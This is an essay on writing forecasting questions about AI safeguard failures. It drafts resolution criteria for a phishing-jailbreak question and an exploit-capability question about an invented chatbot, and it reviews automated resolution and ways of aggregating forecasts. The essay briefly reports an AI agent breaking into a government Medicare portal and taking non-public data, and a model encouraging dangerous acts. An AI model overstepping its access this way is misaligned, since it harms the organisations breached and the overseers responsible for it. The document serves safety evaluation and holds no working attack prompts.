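The text below is about ExampleChat, an invented chatbot, and is headlined "Will a phishing flaw reported in ExampleChat's public service in March 2027 stay open for more than seven days?"

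- **Product and version:** ExampleChat on the developer's public website and apps, in whatever version the developer is serving. Internal and test versions don't count.
- **Qualifying behaviour:** At a user's request, ExampleChat writes an email that poses as a real organisation and asks for a password or payment details. A flaw is any technique that makes it do this.
- **Severity bar:** An attacker could use the email as written, and the technique works in at least 5 of 20 attempts. The developer's acknowledgement that the technique works can replace the attempts.
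- **Window:** The first report, public or to the developer, comes between March 1 and March 31, 2027 (UTC). If the developer finds the flaw itself, its own dated record counts as a report. The clock starts at the report and can run until April 30.
- **Patch or withdrawal:** The clock stops when the technique works in fewer than 5 of 100 attempts, and restarts if a later change lets it work more often. It also stops while the public can't use ExampleChat. All the time on the clock counts towards the seven days, even with gaps.
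- **Evidence deadline:** The evidence is public by June 29, 2027. Forecasting closes on March 31.
- **Resolver:** Two outside testers, whom the question names before it opens, publish a one-page finding. A named third tester decides if they disagree. The platform's staff then apply the finding.
- **Annulment:** The platform annuls the question if ExampleChat is offline for more than 15 days in March and no flaw has qualified, or if the testers can't do their work. A lack of evidence that any flaw qualified gives a No.

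Outside testers should be acceptable to Metaculus, whose checklist allows either its administrators or an external third party to have authority over the resolution.

The severity bar depends only on what the email contains, so a trader gains nothing by sending the email. Metaculus generally discourages questions that would reward people for harmful acts. It also avoids questions that pose a significant risk of spreading dangerous information, so the testers should keep a working prompt private until the developer has fixed the flaw.

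### Three past incidents under the same text

We can test the text on real incidents by changing only the product, behaviour and dates. For GPT-4o in April 2025, we would ask whether it encouraged a user to do something dangerous. For June 2026, we would ask whether Fable 5 wrote code that exploits a software flaw, and whether OpenAI's agent broke into an outside organisation's computer system, as it did with the Medicare portal.

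| Incident | Answer | Answer without the seven-day condition | Deciding facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No | Probably Yes | OpenAI finished the rollback about two days after noticing the problem |
| Fable 5 bypass | No | Disputed | Users had access for only about three days before the withdrawal |
| Medicare breach | No | No | The agent was internal, and nobody had reported the breach by June 30 |

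The GPT-4o answer is No whichever start date is used. The Fable 5 answer depends on excluding the time the model was offline. If that time had counted, the period from Amazon's report to the new filter would have been about 20 days, and the answer could have been Yes if the resolver had decided that an attacker could use the code as written.

The Medicare result is the most worrying. An agent took non-public data from a government portal, and the question would have resolved No without anyone having to consider how serious that was. Allowing internal agents wouldn't be enough to change the answer, because the break-in was over within about an hour and the threshold was seven days. That threshold makes sense for a flaw that people can keep using, but not for a single act.

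The set therefore needs a second question that includes internal agents, uses the date of the act and has no minimum duration. With the same 90-day evidence deadline, this question would have resolved Yes for the Medicare breach.

### Sample criteria for a capability question

The capability question is about ExampleModel, the model behind the chatbot. Its headline is "Will anyone show by June 30, 2027 that the February version of ExampleModel can find and exploit software flaws by itself?"

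- **Product and version:** The snapshot "examplemodel-2027-02-15", with or without the developer's filters. Other versions don't count.
- **Qualifying behaviour:** The model receives a program's source code but no description of any flaw. It finds a flaw and writes code that exploits it, without human edits or hints.
- **Severity bar:** The exploit lets an attacker run commands on the computer. The model succeeds on at least 3 of 20 programs that the testers have prepared and never published, with one attempt at each.
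- **Window:** The test takes place between March 1 and June 30, 2027 (UTC).
- **Patch or withdrawal:** Neither can undo a success. If the developer withdraws the snapshot first, a test by someone who still has access counts.
- **Evidence deadline:** The testers publish the result by September 28, 2027. Forecasting closes on June 30.
- **Resolver:** Two named outside testers run the exploits on their own computers and publish a finding, with a named third to settle disagreements. The platform's staff then apply it.
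- **Annulment:** The platform annuls the question if the programs leak before the test, or if the testers never get access to the snapshot. If they run the test and the model falls short, the answer is No.

This text names a snapshot because a later version's success wouldn't prove that the February version had the capability. It allows tests without filters because it is about what the model can do, regardless of who can use it. A question about what the public could get from the model should require the filters to be on.

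As with any such test, a No would mean only that the model failed this one.

### Whether software can apply long criteria

Detailed criteria would take people less work if software could apply them. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested a system that writes questions and later resolves them. They work for FutureSearch, which built the system.

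AI agents turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each question on its quality, its clarity and how easily software could resolve it. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three, and 1,499 remained after it removed duplicates. All were due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025.

In January 2026, three agents using Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved every question. They disagreed on 131, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties.

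An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand and found that three needed annulment. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound. The software had given two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions, for an estimated error rate of 4.9%, though with so few checks the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The 96% figure may be slightly too high. Forecasters the company hired to rate 149 of the questions rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues also note that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, but many of those run for years, which leaves more time for something unexpected to happen.

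The study's questions were also much simpler than the sample criteria above. The agents were told to produce questions that a person could check in about ten minutes, ideally about a single proposition. The compliance text has eight clauses. If software applied each one correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right only 66% of the time. Some of those mistakes wouldn't change the answer, but we can't assume the study's error rate holds for criteria like these.

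The software did worst when it had to search a database or establish that an obscure event hadn't happened. Resolving a safeguard question as No will often require the second task, because few people would hear about a minor flaw. On their own, the Gemini agents would also have annulled no questions.

One mistake is especially relevant to patches. The question was whether a US government web page would list certain grants during a set period. Gemini looked at the current page, saw that its "last updated" date fell within the period, and resolved the question without checking further. Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page, depending on its instructions. An agent that tests a chatbot after a patch could likewise mistake the chatbot's present behaviour for its past behaviour.

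Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still can't find records that a company hasn't published. For now, it seems sensible for software to collect dated evidence and propose an answer, and for a person to decide. The study's instructions required each agent to list the weak points in its own argument, which would help that person see what to check.

### What the extra questions cost

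Splitting a question also divides the forecasters' attention. Metaculus tries to approve only as many questions as its forecasters can handle. Its cultured meat tournament had 14 questions, many similar to one another, and many drew fewer than 100 predictions. Accuracy on Metaculus seems to improve only slowly after the first ten or so forecasters, so four or five linked questions about a popular chatbot would probably each attract enough people. If the chatbot were little known, it might be hard to attract ten people to any of them.

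Resolvers also have more work. Bosse and colleagues found that resolving one of their simple questions by hand took 13 minutes on average, and up to 55. Making 120 attempts at a jailbreak would take far longer than the 15 minutes or so that Metaculus usually allows. Under the sample criteria, the staff only have to read a one-page finding, but somebody has to recruit the testers and probably pay them. Linking the questions saves some of this work, since one dated record of a flaw can settle several of them.

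Headlines also become harder to write. Metaculus asks for titles that match the criteria, but it also recommends moving tedious details into the fine print. These recommendations conflict when a detail can change the answer. The sample headline mentions the "public service", so readers can tell that internal agents don't count, but it omits the rule that the clock stops while the product is offline, which could have decided the Fable 5 case. A headline that covered every exception would be unreadable, so the writer should test the draft on a few past incidents and include the exceptions that matter most.

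In the discussion of *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post about principles for resolving forecasts, the author warns that focusing on rules in advance isn't always helpful, especially for long-term questions. The clause on internal versions is an example, because it is clear but excludes the Medicare breach, the worst of the three incidents.

### Putting the answers back together

Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot may not want five separate forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a way to produce one overall assessment from many forecasts. The initiative's staff break a broad issue into "drivers" that influence it, then choose "signals", which are specific events or measurements that show where each driver is heading. Forecasters predict the signals, and the staff combine the forecasts into a dashboard, a report or an index.

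An index for a chatbot could combine how often its safeguards fail, how quickly the company repairs them and how much harm the failures do, but it would need a weight for each. A school choosing a chatbot on March 31 would care most about known flaws that are still open. A bank whose customers receive phishing emails would care about every day a flaw was open, even if it has since been fixed. Any index should therefore appear alongside the separate forecasts, so that readers can apply their own weights.

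Margaret Levi, a political scientist who took part in Tetlock's class, doubted that the answers to several small questions could be combined to answer a large one. A country might make several aggressive moves, each for its own reasons, without becoming more likely to take a major action. Tetlock agreed that the small moves don't necessarily imply a larger one, but thought the answers could still support one side of a debate over the other. He suggested asking how likely each answer would be if one side were right, and how likely it would be if the other were.

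If a Yes is twice as likely from a careless company as from a careful one, one Yes should make someone who starts out undecided 67% confident that the company is careless. Three should make them 89% confident if the answers are independent. But one bad flaw could produce all three, and then their confidence should stay much closer to 67%.

Forecasting smaller questions first may improve the forecast on a larger one. For each of 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues gave an AI forecaster the research and forecasts for three to five subquestions. Its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. However, the research on the subquestions took place two days after the original research, so newer information may explain some of this small gain.

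Tetlock also mentions an idea from Drazen Prelec of MIT: have forecasters predict what a panel of experts will conclude at the end of the period. One question in a set about ExampleChat could be whether most of a five-person panel will judge its safeguards adequate for the year. Readers would have a single number for the overall judgement, although forecasters would partly be predicting the panel's standards. The more specific questions would help readers tell whether a low forecast reflected a badly protected chatbot or a strict panel.
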